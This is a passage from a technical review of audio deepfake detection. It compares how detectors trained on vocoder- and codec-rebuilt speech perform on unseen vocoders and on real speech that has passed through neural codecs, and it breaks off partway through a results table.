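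MaskGCT also provides a useful test of the shared decoder. Its codec is based on DAC but has a Vocos decoder. Chen, Du and colleagues compared detectors trained on MaskGCT's own output with detectors trained on rebuilt speech:

| Synthetic training clips | EER on MaskGCT speech made from VCTK | EER on MaskGCT speech made from other recordings |
|---|---|---|
| MaskGCT output | 0.00% | 12.33% |
| Real speech rebuilt by Vocos | 0.40% | 7.99% |
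| Real speech rebuilt by DAC | 22.52% | 56.94% |
| Real speech rebuilt by FACodec | 22.78% | 3.82% |

The detector trained on speech rebuilt by Vocos, with no generated speech in its training data, detected almost all of MaskGCT's output for VCTK speakers. MaskGCT shares its decoder design with Vocos. It also shares its encoder design with DAC, but training on DAC did not help in the same way. This is some of the clearest evidence that a decoder leaves similar traces in rebuilt and generated speech. However, a shared decoder can't explain why training on FACodec, which has the other type of decoder, gave the best result on the other recordings. The researchers suspect that FACodec helps because it separates words, voice and prosody before rebuilding the sound, but that doesn't explain its poor result on VCTK.

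Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* by collecting clips from 40 other systems. The EER of the detector trained on balanced codec data rose from 11.91% to 27.07% on these clips. A different encoder, already trained on a broad mixture of synthetic speech, reached 22.19% without any codec data from this project. Further training on the rebuilt clips did not change that figure. Randomly shifting the average and spread of the encoder's features during training, to imitate unfamiliar systems, lowered it only to 21.80%.

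That encoder came from Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, who trained encoders on over 56,000 hours of real speech and 18,000 hours of speech with artefacts. About two thirds of the speech with artefacts is real speech that a vocoder, codec or audio-restoration system had rebuilt. The largest model had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild without training on it. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of clips from social media and detection platforms, the best EER was 25.78%. The single-encoder detector from Wang and Yamagishi's large study, trained only on real and vocoded speech, had an EER of 43.00% on the same collection. Ge and colleagues' training data also contains about 6,000 hours of text-to-speech and voice conversion, and they did not test how much each part of the data contributed.

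Some studies also add rebuilt speech to other training data. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), a study of fraudulent calls, uses vocoders and codecs to make "pseudo-spoof" clips at scale. *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) rebuilds both the real and the synthetic clips of ASVspoof 2019 with five methods. A diffusion model gave the best results overall, but none of the methods helped on every test set. Rebuilding clips with EnCodec worked best on one test set of EnCodec-generated speech, and rebuilding them with DAC worked best on one made with DAC, which again suggests that detectors learn the traces that particular decoders leave.

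A detector trained on codec-rebuilt speech labelled "synthetic" can learn to flag real speech sent through a codec. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) addresses which label to use.

### Whether the detector learns anything about generated speech

Wang and Yamagishi trained their best small-scale detector on real and vocoded clips, and used generated speech only to decide when to stop training. Its EER of 7.55% on In-the-Wild shows that a detector can do well on generated speech without learning from any examples of it. Something it learned from vocoded speech must therefore also occur in actual fakes.

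Cuccovillo and colleagues conclude that this line of work, including Sun and colleagues' detector, is neural encoding detection (finding out whether a neural network rebuilt the sound) rather than synthetic speech detection in the strict sense. Wang, who co-wrote both studies of vocoded training data, is one of Cuccovillo's co-authors. The group accepts that the method can temporarily ease a shortage of training data, since there are fewer vocoders than complete synthesis systems.

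However, the shared cue may not be specific to vocoders. A vocoder may smooth out small irregularities in speech, and an acoustic model may do the same. A detector that learned from rebuilt clips to notice missing irregularities would then also recognise some of the acoustic model's flaws. The low error rates are consistent with both this kind of detector and one that responds only to vocoding.

Nor do they show that detectors trained in the usual way, on complete text-to-speech systems, rely on the vocoder. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, tested such detectors on speech that F5-TTS had generated and on real recordings rebuilt by the same vocoder, BigVGAN. These are the EERs of a detector with an XLS-R encoder, trained on ASVspoof 2019, for separating each kind of clip from the original recordings:

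| Clips | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech rebuilt by BigVGAN | 38.00% | 45.94% |
| Real speech rebuilt by Vocos | 12.00% | 22.01% |
| Speech generated by F5-TTS with BigVGAN | 15.46% | 3.45% |

The detector could barely detect BigVGAN's trace, but it identified most of the generated speech that came through BigVGAN. It must have used something from the earlier stage, which is evidence against the view that detectors respond mainly to vocoding. It detected Vocos's trace much more easily, so how much a detector relies on the vocoder's trace probably depends on the vocoder.

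Detectors may be responding to something quite superficial, since generated clips also differ from the originals in rhythm and loudness. Changing the volume of the generated LibriSpeech clips alone raised the EER of the light version of AASIST from 28.75% to 40.88%.

Shin and colleagues then trained the XLS-R detector further on speech from a modified F5-TTS. All the synthetic clips had passed through BigVGAN and none of the real ones had, so the detector could have learned to separate them by the vocoder's trace alone. Depending on the training and test recordings, the EER on speech from the original F5-TTS fell to between 0.07% and 5.92%. On real speech rebuilt by BigVGAN, it stayed between about 35% and 47%. The detector had therefore learned little about the trace. However, it could already recognise F5-TTS by other means before this training, and a detector trained from scratch might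 rely on the trace.

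## Detectors tested on vocoders they have not seen

Changing the vocoder can move, weaken or remove the cue a detector uses. Different strides move the upsampling tones, BigVGAN's filtering weakens the folded harmonics, and Vocos avoids the tones from transposed convolutions. A detector that relies on the missing cue will score synthetic speech as real.

Suppose a detector measures the strength of one cue, which averages 0 in real clips and 4 in clips from a familiar vocoder, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 2 gives 2.3% false alarms and 2.3% misses. If a new vocoder leaves only a quarter of the cue, its clips average 1, and the detector misses 84% of them. The EER is 31%, because it is calculated at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which is now 0.5. *What Survives the Codec Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the threshold on familiar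 clips, then counting the missed fakes from DAC, a codec absent from training. Most other studies report only the EER, which may understate how many fakes a detector already in use would miss.

Detectors often don't make more errors on vocoders that differ more from those in their training data, though one would expect them to. For a detector trained on HiFi-GAN, a retrained copy of HiFi-GAN is the smallest change, with new weights but the same layers and strides. BigVGAN is a larger change because it is a new architecture in the same family. Diffusion vocoders, flow-based vocoders such as WaveGlow (which turns noise into speech through reversible steps) and codec decoders may have little in common with HiFi-GAN.

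### Twelve vocoders on the same recordings

*Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShiftySpeech, a benchmark with more than 3,000 hours of synthetic speech, to compare vocoders under controlled conditions. In the main test, twelve vocoders, all trained on LibriTTS, rebuilt the same real recordings from six collections: Japanese and Mandarin read speech, celebrity interviews, audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Within each collection, the voices, words and microphones are therefore the same for every vocoder.

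The detector combines XLS-R with AASIST. Its training data came from WaveFake, a dataset in which several vocoders rebuild the recordings of a single English reader. These are the EERs of a detector that trained only on the real recordings and their HiFi-GAN copies:

| Vocoder in the test | Japanese | Audiobooks | YouTube | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 0.00% | 0.98% | 9.45% | 2.5% |
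| WaveGrad (diffusion) | 0.10% | 5.21% | 13.29% | 6.4% |
| HiFi-GAN, different weights | 0.34% | 8.02% | 16.61% | 8.2% |
| BigVSAN | 0.72% | 10.77% | 20.65% | 10.1% |
| Vocos | 0.70% | 21.85% | 37.11% | 22.5% |
| BigVGAN | 10.48% | 26.12% | 30.84% | 23.4% |

Retraining a vocoder without changing its architecture seems to affect detection little. On the Japanese recordings, the EER for the retrained HiFi-GAN was only 0.34%, even though the speaker and language had also changed. Replacing HiFi-GAN with BigVGAN raised the EER by 10 to 18 percentage points in every collection.

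But a more distant vocoder was sometimes easier to detect. The detector did better on WaveGrad, a diffusion vocoder, than on the retrained HiFi-GAN. Another detector, trained only on WaveGlow, had an EER of 0.12% on Parallel WaveGAN and 43.36% on HiFi-GAN, using the same Japanese recordings. Both are GAN vocoders, so a vocoder's family was a poor predictor of how well a detector would work on it.

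Some vocoders are harder to detect than others. The EER, averaged over seven detectors each trained on a different vocoder, ranged from 7.05% for Parallel WaveGAN to 34.64% for BigVGAN. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of newer vocoders. That fits Lee and colleagues' results on PESQ, an automatic measure of how close rebuilt speech sounds to the original, where BigVGAN scored 4.00 and HiFi-GAN 2.85. Yet BigVSAN, a version of BigVGAN with a different adversarial training method, was much easier to detect than BigVGAN, so the way a vocoder was trained may matter as much as its architecture.

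### From HiFi-GAN to BigVGAN and back

ShiftySpeech has no detector trained on BigVGAN, so it tests transfer in one direction only. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, tested both. Their dataset contains four collections of real speech, with each recording rebuilt by ten vocoders and paired with speech from eleven text-to-speech systems. They trained detectors based on XLS-R on crowdsourced recordings and the output of one vocoder at a time. They then tested each detector on other sentences from the same collection, so the vocoder was the main thing that changed. The EERs were:

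| Vocoder in training | HiFi-GAN | BigVGAN | Vocos | UnivNet | MelGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 0.1% | 49.1% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
| BigVGAN | 41.9% | 28.1% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| Vocos | 9.9% | 28.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| UnivNet | 10.1% | 43.5% | 32.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| MelGAN | 17.6% | 48.6% | 46.6% | 34.5% | 0.2% |

HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN have related designs, but a detector trained on either one failed on the other. The detector trained on HiFi-GAN was almost perfect on HiFi-GAN speech and no better than guessing on BigVGAN speech. The detector trained on BigVGAN did poorly even on BigVGAN speech, and did better on speech from UnivNet, another GAN vocoder.

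Transfer between two vocoders can also work much better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on Vocos had an EER of 9.9% on HiFi-GAN, while one trained on HiFi-GAN had an EER of 47.9% on Vocos. This may be because HiFi-GAN leaves an obvious artifact of its own, which a detector can rely on without learning subtler ones. Vocos may lack such an artifact, in which case the detector would have to learn artifacts that other vocoders share.

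However, the HiFi-GAN detector's cue also appeared in speech made without HiFi-GAN. The detector had an EER of 0.1% on speech from XTTS, which uses a HiFi-GAN vocoder, and 0.4% on speech from Bark, which uses the codec EnCodec. Its EER on F5-TTS was 58.7%, which is worse than guessing. The way the researchers produced or stored the clips could have contributed to the cue.

HiFi-GAN was the best single training vocoder in ShiftySpeech and one of the worst in AUDETER. The studies used different real recordings, different copies of the vocoders and slightly different detectors, so it is hard to say which difference caused the conflicting results. HiFi-GAN is therefore not a reliable choice for training in general.

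### One training vocoder or many

Garg and colleagues recommend less varied training data. Their detector trained on HiFi-GAN alone had an average EER of 9.14% across the twelve vocoders and six collections. Detectors trained on six of the seven vocoders, with a different one left out each time, had average EERs between 13.57% and 14.79%.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the training settings also differed. The single-vocoder detectors trained for 20 rounds and the others for 50, and the single-vocoder detectors used a learning rate ten times higher. The recommendation also depends on choosing the right vocoder. The seven single-vocoder detectors had an average EER of about 18%, and the one trained on WaveGlow had 32.37%. Someone who didn't know in advance which vocoder would work best would probably have done better with a mixture.

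On the Mandarin, celebrity, audiobook and YouTube recordings, every mixture also had a lower EER on Vocos than the HiFi-GAN detector did. On audiobooks, for example, the mixtures had EERs of 15% to 17%, compared with 21.85% for the HiFi-GAN detector. The HiFi-GAN detector's overall advantage came from the other vocoders.

Garg and colleagues support their case with a test on In-the-Wild, in which a combination of five detectors had an EER of 5.70%. Each detector had trained on recordings of only four speakers and HiFi-GAN copies of those recordings. That EER is impressive for so little data, but the two-encoder detector from Wang and Yamagishi's large study had a lower one, 4.07%.

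They also tested whether adding newer vocoders to the training data helps against vocoders released later. These are the EERs on the Japanese recordings:

| Training vocoders | BigVGAN (2022) | iSTFTNet (2022) | Vocos (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 (WaveGlow only) | 45.10% | 31.64% | 8.64% |
| From 2018–2019 | 21.10% | 3.66% | 2.28% |
| From 2018–2020 | 19.90% | 1.48% | 1.40% |
| From 2018–2021 | 15.56% | 1.26% | 1.16% |
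| HiFi-GAN only (2020) | 10.48% | 0.36% | 0.70% |

The study's summary gives 5.20% for BigVGAN in the first row, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results for the same detector give 45.10%. With the higher figure, adding vocoders from 2019 helped much more than the summary suggests. Each step adds more vocoders as well as newer ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of variety. BigVGAN was the hardest of the three to detect at every step.

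The results in AUDETER are more favourable to training on varied systems. Wang and colleagues trained two XLS-R detectors on five vocoders and five text-to-speech systems. The detectors had EERs of 1.5% and 2.6% on unseen vocoders, even though the real recordings came from a new collection. However, AUDETER's ten vocoders include four versions of MelGAN and both BigVGAN and BigVSAN, so some of the unseen vocoders may have been closely related to those used in training.

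More variety can still make a detector worse on some data. When trained on all 21 systems, one of these detectors had an EER of 27.68% on DFADD, a separate collection of text-to-speech output, compared with 11.93% for the version its developers released. Wang and colleagues attribute this to systems with an especially recognisable trace, which can dominate what the detector learns. Among the vocoders, BigVGAN's trace was the most recognisable inside a detector trained on everything, which is surprising given that a detector trained on BigVGAN alone was so poor at finding it.

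A detector was first trained without BigVGAN and the text-to-speech system SparkTTS, which were then added in a second stage. The EER on DFADD fell to 6.27%, while the error on AUDETER rose slightly, from 0.87% to 1.48%. The second stage also penalised the detector for moving too far from what it had learned in the first, so the improvement may not come only from holding back the two systems.

### Looking for marks that vocoders share

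In *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, from the 2026 NDSS security conference, Liu, Chen and colleagues question whether detectors should learn to recognise particular vocoders at all. They point out that the set of vocoder labels is fixed during training and that fakes found online rarely come with such labels. They trained detectors on WaveFake with one of its seven vocoders left out, then tested them on that vocoder, and did the same with LibriSeVoc's six. WaveFake suits this test because its English clips all come from the same reader, so the voice and recording conditions stay the same.

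| Detector | WaveFake, average | WaveFake, worst vocoder | LibriSeVoc, average | LibriSeVoc, worst vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 (self-supervised encoder) | 6.9% | 12.6% | 8.8% | 18.9% |
| RawNet2 | 13.6% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 40.7% |
| RawNet2 that also names the vocoder | 23.7% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 45.2% |

The last row shows Sun and colleagues' method. Training RawNet2 to identify the vocoder as well lowered its EER from 6.8% to 3.9% on WaveFake vocoders it had seen, but raised it by about 10 percentage points on unseen ones. This supports the criticism, although the other detectors also did worse on vocoders left out of training.

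Liu and colleagues looked for a more general cue in the quietest parts of the spectrogram. Real speech has irregular detail there, while rebuilt speech is often too sparse or too uniform. WaveRNN is an exception because it adds energy at high frequencies. They suggest two explanations for the pattern. The first is that training concentrates on loud components because these contribute most to the difference between the original and rebuilt spectrograms. This is doubtful for HiFi-GAN, whose public code compares the logarithms of the energies and so gives quiet components more weight. The second, missing phase information, applies more widely.

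The detector divides each spectrogram into eight overlapping layers. The first contains only points quieter than −70 dB, and each later layer adds louder ones. One network examines the layers as separate images, and another treats them as the frames of a video. Two more networks do the same after a cosine transform, which brings out repeating patterns. A small classifier combines the results. Training penalizes the networks that examine separate images more heavily for mistakes on the quiet layers, so that they rely less on the words spoken.

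Trained on only HiFi-GAN and Parallel WaveGAN, this detector still had an average EER of just 3.9% on WaveFake's five other vocoders. But neither WaveFake nor LibriSeVoc contains BigVGAN, Vocos or a codec decoder. The results show good transfer among older vocoders, but not whether the quiet parts of the spectrogram also reveal speech from the vocoder that was hardest for other detectors.

A small test on commercial services suggests that the cue has some value for detecting speech from newer systems. Liu and colleagues cloned the voices of thirteen volunteers with five online services, including ElevenLabs. The detector, now trained on a mixture of four datasets, had an average EER of 8.3%, and the next best detector had 21.8%. On average, real clips had 2,308 points in the quiet range and cloned clips had 1,325. But the volunteers recorded themselves in bedrooms, offices and a classroom,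 so background noise could explain part of this gap.

### Whether self-supervised encoders solve the problem

Pretraining may enable a self-supervised encoder to detect departures from natural speech that it would not learn from any single vocoder. Wav2Vec2's advantage over RawNet2 in the tests above is consistent with this. In AUDETER, where detectors were trained on five vocoders and five text-to-speech systems, RawNet2 had an EER of 25.4% on unseen vocoders, about ten times that of the XLS-R detectors.

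Detectors with these encoders still make many errors on some vocoders. Every ShiftySpeech detector used XLS-R, and the best of them still had an average EER above 20% on both BigVGAN and Vocos. Wang and colleagues also tested released detectors, without retraining them, on audiobook recordings that the vocoders had rebuilt. One with an XLS-R encoder had an EER of 4.3% on MelGAN, 12.2% on HiFi-GAN, 20.8% on Vocos and 38.2% on BigVGAN. RawNet2's EER was above 36% on every vocoder.

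A classifier that uses an encoder's features can still learn a shortcut. In AUDETER, the HiFi-GAN detector had an XLS-R encoder but still performed near chance on BigVGAN. Encoders also don't always help when the recordings change. When trained on the English part of WaveFake and tested on the Japanese part, Liu and colleagues' Wav2Vec2 detector had an EER of 15.2%, compared with 6.1% for a much simpler network that uses ordinary spectral features.

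### New vocoders and new recordings

When a detector is tested across datasets, speakers, languages and microphones often change along with the vocoder. *Improving Generalization for AI-Synthesized Voice Detection* (2024) compares seen and unseen vocoders across several datasets, so the vocoder may not account for all of the difference in error. Sun and colleagues' test from LibriSeVoc to WaveFake has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues' main tests avoid it by leaving out one vocoder within a dataset. Liu and Liu's tests also stay within a dataset, but they hold out whole generators, not just vocoders.

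Changing only the recordings can raise a detector's error rate as much as changing the vocoder. In AUDETER, the HiFi-GAN detector's EER on HiFi-GAN rose from 0.1% to 44.4% when the recordings came from the US Congress instead of the crowdsourced collection. The same change raised the MelGAN detector's EER on MelGAN only from 0.2% to 3.7%.

In ShiftySpeech, the HiFi-GAN detector's EER rose by about 16 percentage points when the vocoder stayed the same but the recordings changed from Japanese speech to YouTube. It rose by 10 to 18 points when the recordings stayed the same but the vocoder changed from HiFi-GAN to BigVGAN. The two effects don't simply add up, since Vocos was almost as easy to detect as HiFi-GAN on the Japanese recordings but more than twice as hard on YouTube.

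Detection error also varies with the speech dataset for complete text-to-speech systems. Shin and colleagues tested an XLS-R detector on F5-TTS speech, using the same vocoder for each dataset. Its EER was 35.33% for European Parliament speeches, about ten times its EER for VCTK. The detector may have done best on VCTK because it was trained on real speech from that dataset, though from different speakers.

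More varied real speech may help more than additional vocoders. When Wang and colleagues trained two XLS-R detectors on two collections of real speech and only ten of their synthesis systems, the detectors' equal error rates on In-the-Wild were 5.52% and 5.18%. With only one collection of real speech and all the synthesis systems, the rates were 23.71% and 12.13%. The second collection also added clips, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

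The acoustic model can also change along with the vocoder. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) ranks vocoders by how easily six detectors found them, with an AUROC of 0.976 for HiFi-GAN, 0.882 for Vocos and 0.760 for Vocos2D, a version with two-dimensional convolutions. But the HiFi-GAN speech came from XTTS, the Vocos speech from F5-TTS and the Vocos2D speech from GLM-TTS, so the ranking could just as well reflect differences between the three text-to-speech systems.

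Garg and colleagues kept the speaker and the type of vocoder the same and changed the acoustic model. Their detector, trained on real speech rebuilt by HiFi-GAN, made no errors on other rebuilt clips of the same speaker. Its EER was 28.39% on speech generated by Grad-TTS with HiFi-GAN, but 0% on speech generated by Glow-TTS with HiFi-GAN. The systems may have used HiFi-GAN with different weights, which could account for part of the difference. Even so, the name of the vocoder is not enough to predict whether a detector will work.

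## Real speech that has passed through a neural codec or vocoder

A detector that relies on a vocoder's trace may also classify real speech as synthetic if it carries that trace. Researchers test for these false alarms by passing real recordings through a codec or vocoder and checking whether the detector labels the result synthetic.

### Where real speech picks up the trace

Neural codecs are most useful where bandwidth is scarce, so satellite calls are an obvious early use. Speech codecs for 4G and 5G calls typically need at least 13 kbit/s, while Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, says its neural codec NESC needs 1 kbit/s or less. The satellite operator Skylo has completed its first voice calls with neural codecs over narrowband links and has spectrum approvals in 36 countries, according to GSMA's *Skylo Introduces Voice Gateway for NTN Voice Calling on its Commercial Network*.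 Skylo's gateway converts these calls to standard internet-telephony protocols, so the receiving end may have no sign that the speech passed through a neural codec. Viasat demonstrated satellite calls with NESC from a BMW in July 2026, according to APSCC's *Viasat demonstrates first integrated automotive satellite voice call capability with BMW Group* (2026).

As of October 2026, most real-time calls still used the conventional codec Opus rather than a neural one, according to *Neural audio codecs*, a guide by the software company Fora Soft. One obstacle is computing power. Meta's *MLow* (2024) reports that only very expensive phones could run neural codecs reliably, while more than 20% of the company's calls took place on devices with older ARMv7 processors.

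Speech enhancement is probably a more common source. Video-call software often removes noise as people speak, and other tools restore poor recordings later. Some of these tools only turn down the noisy parts of the signal, but others rebuild the speech with a vocoder or codec decoder, and only these should leave a vocoder trace. There seem to be no public figures on how much real speech passes through neural codecs or this kind of enhancement.

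### The case against relying on the trace

Cuccovillo and colleagues predict that today's detectors will become obsolete. They argue as follows:

1. A vocoder's trace is easier to learn than the errors in generated features.
2. Detectors trained on real and synthetic speech therefore learn mainly the trace.
3. Neural codecs will replace conventional ones, so real speech will increasingly carry the trace too.
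4. Detectors will then mistake real speech for synthetic.

Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could run it through a freely available neural codec, and a detector might then classify it as fake. This attack could work even if neural codecs stayed rare.

The main evidence that traces are easy to learn comes from Moussa, Bergmann and Riess (2024), in *Unmasking Neural Codecs*. They applied a simple filter that strengthens high frequencies to two-second clips, then trained a logistic regression on the spectrum. It had to decide whether a clip was uncompressed or had passed through Google's Lyra-V2, Meta's EnCodec or Descript's codec, DAC. They also trained three deep networks for the same task. The training clips came from LibriSpeech audiobooks, and the test clips came either from LibriSpeech or from TSP, a set of studio recordings without echo. These are the F1 scores, out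 of 100, for logistic regression and the deep network ResNet-18:

| Clips | Logistic regression, LibriSpeech | ResNet-18, LibriSpeech | Logistic regression, TSP | ResNet-18, TSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 88.0 | 99.9 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Lyra-V2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| EnCodec | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| DAC | 92.8 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 0.0 |

On the familiar data, LibriSpeech, ResNet-18 was clearly better than logistic regression, although logistic regression did well for such a simple method. On the unfamiliar data, TSP, both still recognised Lyra-V2 and EnCodec. They failed mainly at telling DAC from uncompressed speech, and ResNet-18 labelled 98% of the DAC clips uncompressed. So some codecs leave traces that are easy to learn and recognisable in new recordings, while DAC's traces are much fainter. These results are more mixed than Cuccovillo and colleagues' summary,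 which is that the simple classifier performed about as well as the deep networks on familiar data and that both failed similarly on unfamiliar data.

Recognising an unfamiliar codec was harder. A logistic regression trained to detect Lyra-V2 averaged only 53% accuracy on the other two codecs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on DAC worked better, with 89% accuracy on EnCodec and 74% on Lyra-V2. Moussa and colleagues suggest that training on a codec with subtle marks helps.

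Even if a trace is easy to find, a detector may not use it. Cuccovillo and colleagues infer that detectors use the trace from how much those detectors depend on silence and background noise. But Shin and colleagues' detector caught most F5-TTS speech while barely responding to the trace of the F5-TTS vocoder. The forecast that neural codecs will become the norm is also uncertain, because few calls use them so far. The best evidence for the argument therefore comes from tests on real speech that carries the trace.

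### Encoding only the real clips

Cuccovillo and colleagues tested three recent detectors with an XLS-R encoder, using the developers' released weights. XLSR-AASIST adds the AASIST classifier, XLSR-SLS combines features from all the encoder's layers, and XLSR-Mamba processes the features forwards and backwards in time. The researchers passed the real clips in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data through one neural codec at a time and left the synthetic clips unchanged.

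Performance dropped considerably with every codec except DAC. The synthetic clips kept their original scores, so, as Cuccovillo and colleagues point out, the whole drop came from real clips scoring as more synthetic. DAC may be an exception because its artifacts are so faint.

In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of the same type, also trained on ASVspoof 2019, with a fixed threshold. They counted rebuilt real speech as real, so the detector's accuracy was only 2% on WaveFake and 10% on CVoiceFake, which both consist of vocoded speech. The detector also classified 82% of enhanced real speech as fake.

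Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors probably use vocoder and codec artefacts as a shortcut. However, the same detector was only 8.7% accurate on real speech that had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, without a vocoder. It evidently rejects many kinds of unfamiliar real audio, so these artefacts may explain only some of its false alarms.

The dataset from *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* allows a better-controlled comparison. Xiao, Lux and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on ordinary real recordings and speech from four text-to-speech systems. Three of these systems use the decoders of the codecs EnCodec, Mimi and DAC. None uses XCodec2. The researchers then passed real test clips through all four codecs and measured how well the detector could separate them from synthetic speech:

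| Real clips in the test | Codec's decoder used by fakes in training | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | – | 10.67% |
| XCodec2 | No | 10.92% |
| DAC | Yes | 17.75% |
| EnCodec | Yes | 24.50% |
| Mimi | Yes | 31.03% |

Passing real speech through XCodec2 barely changed the EER, whereas each of the codecs associated with fakes in training raised it. A second detector showed the same pattern. The fakes used to train both detectors were all generated speech, not real recordings passed through a codec, so this is strong evidence that a detector can learn the traces of particular codecs from ordinary training. Testing more than one unfamiliar codec would make the evidence stronger, since XCodec2 may leave fewer traces than the others.

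Neural processing can make detection worse or better. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that EnCodec substantially reduced detection performance despite its high sound quality. But running corrupted clips through Adobe's speech enhancement tool before testing them improved detection, especially for clips with added noise or MP3 compression. Enhancement may remove noise that hides the differences between real and synthetic speech. A detector could then rank the clips more accurately, even if its fixed threshold produced more false alarms.

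### Encoding real and synthetic clips alike

In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik passed both real and synthetic clips through seven neural codecs. Their dataset, ANC-Spoof, contains 158,713 original clips from ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and the older Fake-or-Real collection, along with 1,110,991 encoded copies. Each copy keeps the label of its original.

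They tested seven existing detectors. Three of these had learned from codec-rebuilt speech labelled "synthetic": a wav2vec 2.0 detector with AASIST, and two detectors from Ge and colleagues' study, MMS-300M and XLS-R-2B. Each cell in this table gives the EER on the original clips, followed by the average for the seven codecs:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
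| AASIST | 0.83% → 7.54% | 43.02% → 38.33% | 44.13% → 24.13% |
| XLSR-SLS | 0.24% → 6.21% | 7.46% → 25.43% | 10.16% → 38.57% |
| CLAD | 1.11% → 6.94% | 36.35% → 35.60% | 40.76% → 47.24% |
| RawNet2 | 3.81% → 9.28% | 37.48% → 35.94% | 38.95% → 45.67% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, codec-trained | 3.81% → 17.59% | 9.61% → 23.78% | 0.67% → 34.31% |
| MMS-300M, codec-trained | 0.69% → 29.47% | 2.50% → 38.43% | 2.31% → 28.45% |
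| XLS-R-2B, codec-trained | 0.15% → 30.23% | 1.32% → 27.77% | 1.01% → 51.20% |

XLS-R-2B went from nearly perfect to chance on Fake-or-Real. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that training on speech rebuilt by a codec makes detectors more vulnerable to neural compression. The best support for this comes from ASVspoof, where all seven detectors started with EERs below 4% and encoding raised the error much more for the three codec-trained detectors than for the other four.

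On the other two datasets, AASIST, CLAD and RawNet2 already had EERs between 36% and 44% before encoding, so they had little performance left to lose. AASIST improved on Fake-or-Real. XLSR-SLS is a fairer comparison because it worked reasonably well on the original clips. After encoding, its EERs on these two datasets were within the range of the codec-trained detectors' EERs, although those detectors had lost more of their accuracy.

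Loss of sound quality may also contribute. Conventional codecs at about 12 kbit/s raised XLS-R-2B's EER on Fake-or-Real to 35.67%, but at 96 kbit/s the EER was back down to 1.06%.

The effect also varied widely by codec. These are the ASVspoof results for XLSR-SLS, one of the detectors that Cuccovillo and colleagues tested, and for XLS-R-2B:

| Codec | XLSR-SLS | XLS-R-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 0.15% |
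| DAC | 0.52% | 10.25% |
| Mimi | 1.14% | 30.02% |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 1.93% | 29.96% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 3.21% | 38.60% |
| BigCodec | 4.80% | 20.38% |
| SNAC | 13.30% | 43.63% |
| WavTokenizer | 18.59% | 38.76% |

DAC was again the least harmful, but it still raised the error of XLS-R-2B, which had trained on codec-rebuilt speech, to more than 10%.

An EER alone doesn't show which clips the detector misjudged. The EER would be about 50% whether a codec made all speech look synthetic or all speech look real. Abdullah and colleagues interpret their results as false alarms on real speech but don't report errors separately for real and synthetic clips.

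Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separate the two effects by encoding one class at a time. With $B$ for the real clips, $S$ for the synthetic clips and $C$ for the codec, they measure

$$H_1 = \mathrm{EER}(C(B), S), \qquad H_2 = \mathrm{EER}(B, C(S))$$

A high $H_1$ means that encoded real speech resembles synthetic speech. A high $H_2$ means that the codec hides the evidence in synthetic speech.

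For AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates gave a high $H_1$ and a low $H_2$, so the errors were mostly false alarms. X-Codec, which also encodes information about the content of speech, had the opposite effect and mainly made fakes harder to detect. Abdullah and colleagues' interpretation is therefore plausible for some codecs but not all. A low $H_2$ doesn't prove that a codec preserves the flaws of synthetic speech, because the detector may be responding to traces left by the codec itself.

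Kim and colleagues also found that DAC can impair detection at low bitrates. When they encoded both real and synthetic clips at 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER was 63.47%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tended to score real clips as more synthetic than the fakes. Moussa and colleagues had used DAC at 8 kbit/s, where it leaves much fainter artifacts. Codecs for satellite calls are meant to work at 1 kbit/s or less, so a detector that works on DAC-coded speech at the usual bitrate may still fail on such calls.

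### Teaching the detector to ignore the codec

Abdullah and colleagues then trained a detector, PCL-NET, on original clips and their encoded copies, with the same label for both. If $z_i$ denotes the XLS-R features of an original clip and $z_i^c$ those of its copy, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - z_i^c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises wrong labels for either version of a clip. The second is a consistency loss, which sums the absolute differences between the two sets of features and averages the total over $N$ clips. Lowering it requires the encoder to produce similar features with and without the codec, so the classifier has less trace of the codec to use.

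PCL-NET had an average EER of 12.77% on encoded clips, compared with 28.67% for the seven existing detectors. But that average includes the detectors that barely worked on the original clips. A version of PCL-NET trained without encoded copies or the consistency loss is a better baseline, and it averaged about 24.1%. In this table, the full version trained with all seven codecs:

| Test | Baseline | Full version |
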